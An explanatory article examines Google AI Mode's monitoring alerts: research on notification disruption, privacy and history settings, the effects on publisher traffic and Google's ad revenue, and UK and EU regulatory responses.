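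People often check their phones without being prompted. In *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021) had 37 people wear small cameras and recorded 1,130 instances of phone use. The users started 89% of these themselves, and only 11% followed a notification. However, these figures cover all phone use, much of which is habit, and do not measure how often people repeat a particular search.

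That probably depends on the request. Someone looking for a flat or a sold-out console may check listings several times a day. Few people check every day for new restaurants, which was the first use Robby Stein suggested. For most people, then, a restaurant alert is an extra interruption. They may well welcome the news, but the alert doesn't save them any attention.

The evidence that alerts replace checks is mixed. If they do, people should check more when their alerts are off. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) tested this with 20 office workers, who spent a week without new-email notifications. Some checked their email more often, while others could concentrate better on their work. In *Sound of Silence*, Liao and Sundar (2022) found that, among 138 iPhone users, those who kept their phones silent checked them more. But the participants had chosen their own settings,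 and people who check constantly may silence their phones because they don't need the sound.

A newer experiment avoided that problem by asking Android users to turn off notifications for a week. *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker and colleagues, 2024) used logs from about 200 phones and found no significant change in how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. On this evidence, adding alerts would not reduce phone checking much for the average person. A monitoring task has a better chance of reducing it, because the task tracks one specific thing and the user has a reason to stop looking for it.

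That reason is only as strong as the user's trust in the task, and the Lifehacker tester's World Cup task produced no updates in a day. A sensible person who badly wants a console would therefore keep checking the shop. They would also get the alerts, so monitoring might take up more of their attention overall, although it could help them get the console.

An alert distracts people even before they read it. In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification* (2015), Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert gave students a dull computer task that required constant concentration. The students made more errors when their phones rang or buzzed, even though they did not pick them up.

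Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) studied the effect in daily life in *"Silence Your Phones"*. Their 221 participants spent one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of the way. They reported more inattention and hyperactivity in the week with alerts. Because the phone's location also changed, part of the effect may have come from having it nearby. Participants also rated themselves and knew which week they were in, and some may have expected to feel more distracted with alerts on.

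Frequent checking can be stressful too. In an earlier experiment by Kushlev and Dunn, *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015), 124 adults limited themselves to checking email three times a day for a week. They felt less stressed than in a week when they checked as often as they liked. This supports the idea that an alert could be worthwhile if it replaced a dozen checks.

Turning off every notification has drawbacks. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2017) had 30 volunteers do this on all their devices for 24 hours. The volunteers felt less distracted and more productive than on an ordinary day, but also less connected to other people, and some worried about not replying as quickly as others expected. About two thirds planned to change how they handled notifications, and half of the participants were still following their plans two years later.

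The drawbacks in that study were mostly social, and they hardly apply to monitoring. Nobody is waiting for a reply to an alert about a tent, so silencing it is much less of a problem than silencing a message from a friend.

Monitoring alerts would also be a small part of most people's notifications. *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) found that 15 people each received an average of about 64 a day. One more a week would make no noticeable difference, and the five a day from 72 forgotten tasks would add about 8%.

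### Instant alerts or a daily summary

If alerts are disruptive partly because of when they arrive, delivering several together should help. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*. For two weeks, 237 smartphone users in India received their notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all.

Participants who got notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got them as usual. Hourly batches had little effect. Participants who got no notifications saw few of the benefits and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing something. Predictable delivery therefore seems to work better than constant interruption or no notifications, though these results also come mainly from self-reports.

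The experiment delayed all notifications, including personal messages. Moving only AI Mode's alerts into a summary would have a much smaller effect, since the other 60 or so notifications would still arrive at any time of day. Another reason for a summary is that many tasks don't need immediate alerts. News about a restaurant or children's holiday activities can wait until evening.

A summary is nearly useless for short-lived events. A daily summary, like a daily check, would come during a two-hour restock only 8% of the time, and three evenly spaced summaries a day would raise that to 25%. A user with both kinds of task would therefore do best with instant alerts for the console and a summary for everything else.

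Google has not described a setting that lets users choose between the two for each task. The Lifehacker tester got a daily summary, but it is unclear why. Someone who prefers summaries could use a scheduled action in the Gemini app instead. iPhone users can also add the Google app to the phone's scheduled summary, but that delays the app's other notifications too.

Android users can also turn off notifications in the Google app by category, such as weather or sports, according to the help page *Change your Google notifications*. They can stop notifications about a single topic or silence the whole app in the phone's settings. Google has not said whether monitoring has its own category, which would let users silence the unrequested notifications and keep the alerts they set up.

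### What a task reveals

A search for a rare illness may come from a student, a worried relative or someone who heard its name on television. A user who asks for news of clinical trials for that illness within 50 miles, and keeps the task running for eight months, is much more likely to have it or be close to someone who does. A task for flats under $1,700 records a budget and a plan to move, and a task for news of redundancies at a particular company suggests that the user works there. Repeated searches can reveal the same things, but a task puts the subject, the exact criteria and the length of the interest in one record.

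Other people may also see the notifications. An alert about a clinical trial could appear on a locked phone during a meeting, weeks after the user set up the task. Users can prevent this by hiding notification content on the lock screen, preferably before starting a sensitive task.

### The new history settings

In 2026 Google began replacing the settings for saved history and personalisation in Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. Users previously managed both through Web & App Activity and Search Personalization. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the two new settings work independently. Search Services History controls whether Google saves what a person does in these services, and Personalized Recommendations controls whether it uses account information to tailor results, feeds and AI answers.

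Google carried over people's earlier choices. If the old settings were both on or both off, the new ones are the same. Someone who had allowed Google to save activity but had turned off personalisation now has only the history setting on. Google emailed users about the change, as Search Engine Roundtable reported, but anyone who ignored the email still has settings based on a choice they may have made years before AI Mode existed.

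Besides search terms, the saved history includes the results people view, AI Mode's answers, the ads they click, their general location and data from apps they have connected, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. If Google treats an update as an ordinary AI Mode answer, it saves the update as well as the instruction. The history may also include images, audio and video. In *Google just changed a major privacy setting*, Caswell (2026) describes immediately turning off a switch in response. Users can stop Google from saving media without turning off the rest of their history.

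Google added two more options in November. Temporary threads, which Google promotes for private searches in *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (2026), leave no entry in the user's history. Google also announced a setting that will let people keep their history while opting out of AI training. According to McNeal's *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (2026), it will reach users worldwide over the coming months.

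| What the user does | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off Search Services History | Google saves no new activity to the account and does not train generative AI on it, unless the user sends feedback | Google can still use older history until the user or auto-delete removes it |
| Turns off Personalized Recommendations | Google stops tailoring results, feeds and AI answers to the user's interests | Search still uses current location, recent searches and saved addresses |
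| Opts out of AI training (not yet available to everyone) | Google does not train generative AI on future activity in Search services | Google keeps saving history |
| Opens a temporary thread | AI Mode ignores past preferences, and the conversation does not affect later personalisation | The user's ordinary settings |

A request for restaurants "near me" should still work after the user turns off Personalized Recommendations. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* gives "pizza near me" as an example of a search that still uses the user's current location. It is less clear which location a monitoring task uses when the user travels. Someone who sets up a task in Leeds and then spends a week in Lisbon might want alerts about either city.

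Temporary threads are probably unsuitable for monitoring. *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved* (Keverenge, 2026) describes each thread as completely detached from the user's account, but Search needs some link to the account, or at least to the phone, to deliver an alert weeks later. The people most likely to want a temporary thread, such as those with a new diagnosis, may therefore have to choose between privacy and monitoring.

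### Whether monitoring works with history off

Google does not state whether a user can run a monitoring task with Search Services History off, but it has explained how the setting affects other features. In April, Google told users that they could share an AI Mode answer only if history was on. According to the AI Mode help page, people can still ask questions with history off but cannot return to earlier ones.

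*How to use Google's new information agents* says that active tasks appear in AI Mode history, so Google may store them there. It also says that features that rely on past activity may be unavailable when history is off. But a task is more like a saved item, such as a stock watchlist, than a record of past searches, and Google could easily store it separately.

A user can partly answer the question by turning history off, asking AI Mode to monitor something that changes every day, and seeing whether the task appears and sends an alert. This test would not show what happens to an existing task when its owner turns history off later. The same doubt applies to auto-delete, which removes history after a period the user chooses. A task that waits two years for a film could outlast the conversation that created it. Until Google explains the rule, it makes sense to check the task list after changing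 these settings.

### Deletion and human review

A deleted AI Mode conversation can remain for up to 24 hours in My Activity, the page where Google lists a person's saved activity. If the conversation began with an AI Overview, Google may have saved two entries, and deleting the one in AI Mode history leaves the original query in Search history. The same could be true of a suggested task, since the search that prompted the suggestion is presumably a separate entry. Someone who wants to remove all evidence of an interest would therefore also need to search My Activity for the subject.

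Google may also show saved searches and AI answers to human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies. Reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, wrong or harmful and suggest a better one, and Google uses their feedback to improve its models. They also look for violations of Google's terms. Before data goes to outside reviewers or into training, Google disconnects it from the user's account, and it uses filters to remove identifying and sensitive details. Google asks permission before sending outside reviewers a user's images, audio or video.

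These precautions may work less well for monitoring tasks than for ordinary searches, because a precise condition can identify someone without naming them. A filter can detect a phone number, but it could miss a request to be told when the flat above the bakery on a particular street comes up for rent. Following Stein's advice to tell AI Mode "exactly what to look for" makes alerts more accurate, but it also makes the stored record more revealing.

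Google keeps the data it uses to train its models for up to four years. That data is no longer connected to an account, so deleting the history afterwards presumably does not remove it. The new training opt-out applies only to future activity, so it is more useful to someone who turns it on before starting a sensitive task.

### Gmail, Photos and accounts that someone else manages

Personal Intelligence lets AI Mode use a person's previous searches and, if they agree, their Gmail and Google Photos. Google began testing the Gmail and Photos connection in January 2026 and extended it to nearly 200 countries in May, according to PPC Land. Users must be at least 18 and have both history and personalised recommendations turned on.

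A person who connects Gmail to get better answers in AI Mode also gives Google's other Search services, including Maps, Shopping and Flights, access to it. They can disconnect it at any time. Stein did not list Gmail or Photos among the sources that monitoring checks, and Google has not said that monitoring requires connecting them, so there is no evident reason to do so just to follow a price or a restaurant.

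Parents can manage a supervised child's account settings in Google's Family Link app. Children can evidently reach AI Mode, since Common Sense Media tested it with accounts for ages 11 and 15, but Google has not said whether those accounts can run monitoring tasks. Google does not use Search Services History from school accounts to train generative AI, but it is gradually introducing personalisation for students. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* gives the example of using a student's past science queries to make an explanation more relevant.

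Search history is unavailable on a work account if the organisation has turned off the "Search and Assistant" service for its Google accounts, and only an administrator can enable it. If monitoring turns out to need Search history, employees of these organisations will not be able to use monitoring from their work accounts.

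## Effects on websites and advertising

Monitoring can also reduce the income of the sites it draws on, even when its updates are accurate. A local news site earns money by showing advertisements to its readers, who may not open the page if an update has already given them the news. Xu and colleagues report that the expansion of AI Overviews has already coincided with a measurable fall in publishers' traffic.

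### Whether monitoring reduces visits

The argument that monitoring will cost websites visits has three premises:

1. People who set up a monitoring task stop repeating the search.
2. The update tells them enough that few of them open its links.
3. Alerts do not bring enough visits to replace those that the repeated searches would have brought.

Suppose a person would have made n more searches, each leading to v website visits on average, and monitoring replaces a share s of them. If Search sends a alerts and each leads to c visits, then:

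change in visits = ac − nsv

In a field experiment described below, people made about 0.52 visits per search with ordinary Google Search and 0.36 with AI Mode. These figures are rough stand-ins for v and c. If someone would have searched for the price of a tent 60 times in a month, and monitoring replaces three quarters of those searches, they make about 23 fewer visits. Ten alerts would add back fewer than four visits if each alert led to as many visits as an AI Mode search. At these rates, websites gain visits only if each alert replaces fewer than 0.7 searches on average.

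People may keep searching, though, because the evidence that alerts replace checks is mixed. If monitoring replaced only a tenth of the tent buyer's searches, websites would lose about three visits and gain between three and four. But some buyers go straight to the shop's page without using Google. An alert they trust could replace those visits too, and the formula doesn't count them.

Google responds to the second premise by saying that its AI features send people to websites. Its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes prominent links, previews of the linked pages, and a setting that lets people choose the sites they want to see more often. Whether users click probably depends on the task. Someone who wants a tent can't buy it from an update, but someone interested in a new restaurant may need only the address and opening date that the update gives.

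The third premise fails for people who would never have searched again. Someone who gets one alert a month about new restaurants and would otherwise have forgotten the subject makes about one extra visit every three months at AI Mode's rate. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors in October that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", according to Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). He presumably meant that people would not otherwise have made them. He gave no figure for monitoring. Suggested tasks seem the most likely source of extra visits from monitoring.

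Research on news aggregators also partly supports Google's side. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites studies in which other publishers lost visits when Google News dropped Associated Press stories, and Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News was unavailable in Spain. But an aggregator shows a headline and sends the reader elsewhere for the story. An alert with only a headline might do the same, while a full written update gives people less reason to visit the source.

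The number of lost visits also overstates the harm to some sites. Most of the tent buyer's 23 lost visits would have shown an unchanged price, so the shop loses little, and the alert may bring it a sale. A site that earns money from advertisements loses a little revenue with every missed visit, so the argument about lost visits is much stronger for publishers than for shops.

### What studies of clicks have found

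No published study appears to measure how monitoring affects website visits. The closest research concerns AI Overviews, with a little on AI Mode.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software and who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew repeated the searches in April, and 18% produced an AI summary. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a link in the summary itself on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% on pages without one.

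Those figures do not show that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows summaries mostly for longer searches and questions, and people who ask a question may click less anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, some of Pew's researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same data, adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for differences between users. The odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary appeared, although the gap narrowed for longer searches. They caution that observational data cannot establish cause. The researchers also collected the result pages by running the searches again weeks later, so some users may have seen a different page.

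In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided the problem by randomly choosing who saw the summaries. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and followed them for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension left Google unchanged for one group, removed AI Overviews for another, and sent a third to AI Mode for every search.

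| Searches | What users saw | Clicks to websites per search | Searches with no such click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that trigger an AI Overview | Overview shown | 0.38 | 72% |
| Those that trigger an AI Overview | Overview hidden | 0.61 | 54% |
| All | Ordinary Google Search | 0.52 | 60% |
| All | Overviews hidden | 0.64 | 50% |
| All | AI Mode | 0.36 | 70% |

AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. On other searches, where the extension had no overview to hide, the first two groups clicked about equally often, which strongly suggests that the overviews caused the drop. PPC Land reported that the paper was revised in June and that the new estimate is 39.8%.

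The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, while those lower down made no measurable difference. An update is more like an overview at the top, since the user reads Google's text first and may see no ordinary results at all.

The experiment also tested two of Google's replies to publishers. One is that people search more often with its AI features, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Users who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and those who did not made about 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true increase could be much larger, but total clicks still fell. On searches that trigger an overview, users who saw the overviews made about 16 clicks over the two weeks and those who did not made 23 or 24.

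Google has also claimed that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In a later summary of the work, Agarwal and Sen reported no difference in how long people stayed on the websites or how often they left immediately. Links inside the overviews produced about 8% of all clicks.

The AI Mode results are more relevant to monitoring but less reliable. Many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were no longer a random sample. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained. That would tend to overstate clicks per search, but they were still 31% lower than in ordinary Google Search.

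Effects on individual websites vary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in the main German- and French-speaking markets until after the study ended that December. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

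This fall is much smaller than the one in the field experiment, partly because it averages over people who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole fall came from American readers, their visits would have dropped by 12% to 14%. That estimate is probably too high, since Google extended overviews to other countries during the same months.

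Reddit, by contrast, gained activity from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared ordinary Reddit communities with adult ones, which Google leaves out of its AI answers. The gains shrank after AI Mode arrived, mainly in communities about things people have to try for themselves. A forum thread about a new restaurant, for example, might therefore get fewer visits from an AI Mode update than from an AI Overview.

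Chatbots send even fewer people to websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers led to a visit, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison overstates the difference, because people also use ChatGPT for jobs that need no website, such as rewriting an email. People also made fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo after they started using ChatGPT. Monitoring might likewise replace some searches, though a monitoring task answers far fewer kinds of question than a chatbot does.

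Together these studies make it quite plausible that most people who read an AI-written answer do not open its links, which is the second premise. They leave the other two premises largely untested, because no participant was waiting for news or received an alert. Researchers could test those two by recruiting people who want the same kind of news, offering monitoring to a random half, and comparing the two halves' total visits to relevant sites over a few months.

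### What site owners can see

Google's free Search Console service shows website owners how their pages perform in Search. In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate reports on AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. At first these showed how often a site's pages appeared (impressions) but not clicks. According to Schwartz's *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (2026), the reports began reaching owners worldwide on 31 August, along with a control for opting out.

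TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks* pointed out that site owners could not check Google's figure against their own data, because the clicks were missing from it. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reported that since 1 December owners can see clicks and the click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click). Google also plans to group the queries behind those impressions and to show what share of a site's impressions comes from AI features.

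Monitoring is part of AI Mode, so the AI Mode figures may include its updates, but Google's June announcements do not mention monitoring. It is also unclear what would count as an impression. If a site is named in 1,000 alerts, and 200 people open them and 50 click through to the site, its click-through rate would be 5% if Google counts every alert sent, or 25% if it counts only those opened. Unless Google reports monitoring separately, a site owner cannot tell a visit prompted by an alert from one that followed an ordinary AI Mode question.

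Even a separate report would show only the visits that monitoring brings. A website owner cannot see the searches people would have made without it, so clicks from updates could rise while total visits fall.

### What site owners can refuse

The opt-out control lets site owners stop Google from showing their site in its AI answers in Search or basing those answers on it. The site then gets no visits from the AI answers, but Google promises not to use the choice to rank it in other search results. The control should cover monitoring updates if Google treats them like other AI Mode answers, though the company has not confirmed this. It is also unclear whether the control affects a shop's listings in the Shopping Graph, which the shop can supply to Google directly.

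Opting out may not bring visits back. Suppose three local blogs report that a ramen bar is opening, and one opts out. AI Mode can write the same update from the other two, so the blog that opted out loses its link and readers still have little reason to visit it. A blog that is the only source has more leverage, because users may not hear about the opening until another site reports or repeats the news. Agarwal and Sen make a similar point about AI Overviews, which reduce visits to a publisher whether or not it takes part.

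Opting out could harm a shop, because a customer waiting for a tent to fall below $75 might get an alert about a competitor's offer instead of the shop's.

Google also issued guidance in November 2026 on a crawler called Google-Agent, but it is not known whether monitoring tasks use it. Monitoring may not require it, since Search could check requests against pages that Google's ordinary crawler has already fetched. In that case, monitoring would not appear separately in a website's logs, and blocking Google-Agent would not keep a page out of updates.

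Google may eventually pay some publishers. In September, it was testing a scheme that pays them when their content contributes to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to *Google Tests Paying Publishers For AI Answers Via Search Console* (Southern, 2026). Agarwal and Sen think that paying for each citation could help but would not replace everything a visit provides. Someone who reads about a local story in an update may not even notice who reported it, whereas a reader who visits the news site may subscribe or come back without Google's help.

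### Advertising in AI Mode

Google makes most of its Search revenue from advertisements, and AI Mode earns less from them than traditional Search does. When its parent company, Alphabet, reported third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, Schindler partly blamed "lower monetization" in AI Mode for slower growth. Revenue from Search and related services grew 12% to just over $63 billion, compared with 14.5% a year earlier. Growth had slowed for the second quarter in a row, and AI Mode was one of the reasons Google gave (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*).

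Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, reported that the next day's fall erased nearly $500 billion of Alphabet's market value. Yet Search queries grew at their fastest annual rate in five years, though Google did not publish the rate.

Alphabet's filing shows that clicks on advertisements rose 8% and the average price of a click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these account for revenue growth of about 12%. Queries probably grew by more than 8%, and if so, people clicked fewer advertisements per query than a year earlier.

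Google is trying to close the gap by putting more advertisements in AI Mode. In late October it extended them worldwide after testing them in the United States. It is also introducing "multi-turn" advertisements, which can appear as a conversation continues.

It is less clear whether alerts carry advertisements. PPC Land found no statement from Google about this in June, and the October announcements were about searches and conversations, not alerts. A phone notification has little room for an advertisement, but the full update has more. If updates open as ordinary AI Mode conversations, a user who asks a follow-up question might see advertisements even if the alert had none.

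Without advertisements in updates, monitoring could reduce Google's income as well as publishers'. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked between 0.02 and 0.06 advertisements per search, depending on the kind of search. At those rates, the 45 searches that monitoring replaces for the tent buyer would have produced about one to three paid clicks. The true number is probably higher, because people looking for a product see more advertisements than people looking for a fact. Google loses no advertising income from the restaurant fan, who would not have searched again.

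AI Overviews do not seem to have the same drawback for Google. Hiding them had no measurable effect on ad clicks, although these were so rare that the experiment could have missed a modest change. Overviews therefore reduce visits to websites without clearly reducing Google's revenue, while monitoring could reduce both.

### What an alert is worth to a shop

Schindler described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", a marketing term for the stage when people are still deciding what to buy. Someone who asks to be told when a particular tent falls below $75 has already chosen a product and named a price, so that alert could be worth far more to a shop than an average AI Mode question.

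Suppose 1,000 people are waiting for a pair of headphones to come back into stock. If 300 of them open the link in the alert and 60 buy, at a profit of $20 each, the shop makes $1,200. It could pay up to $4 a click without losing money. But if the shop has only 50 pairs and expects to sell them within an hour anyway, it earns nothing extra from the alert. Restock alerts are therefore less valuable to sellers when a product is scarce, even though that is when buyers find them most useful.

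Price alerts could also influence prices. Suppose a tent costs a shop $60 and sells for $90, and 40 people have asked to be told when it falls below $80. If the shop cuts the price to $79 and ten of them buy, it makes an extra $190. But it also loses $11 on every customer who would have paid $90, so the cut lowers its profit if there are more than 17 such customers. A shop that knew how many people were waiting, and at what price, could judge much better whether to cut the price. This information would be an obvious product for Google to sell, but there is no evidence that Google gives it to shops.

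Selling places in alerts would give Google a conflict of interest. A user who asked for the tent at any price below $80 would want to hear about a shop offering it at $72, but another shop might pay for its $78 offer to appear. In ordinary search results, users can compare a sponsored link with the others on the page. An alert may have room for only one offer, so users would depend more on Google to label paid offers and choose fairly.

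### Decisions by competition authorities

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in regulating Google's use of publishers' content in AI answers. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give them figures for impressions, clicks and click-through rates. The main rules take effect in December 2026, and controls for individual pages are due in March 2027. These requirements probably explain why Google tested the opt-out in the UK first and added click figures to Search Console on 1 December.

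The order does not require Google to pay publishers. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, called the rules only a first step. According to Stronach in *Study*, he objected that they give publishers no way to earn money from the use of their content and leave unclear how the CMA would enforce them. Google's payment trial in September partly addresses the first objection, but the trial is voluntary and Google can end it at any time.

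Page-level controls could suit monitoring better than the current choice, which applies to a whole site. A local newspaper might let AI Mode use its event listings, since an alert could bring people to a concert the paper sponsors, but withhold its investigations. AI Mode could still draw on other sites that repeat the paper's reporting.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI answers. It is examining whether Google uses the content without paying publishers fairly and without letting them refuse unless they give up their place in Search. Opening an investigation does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. Google's promise not to use the opt-out as a ranking signal is directly relevant to whether publishers can refuse, but not to whether they are paid fairly.
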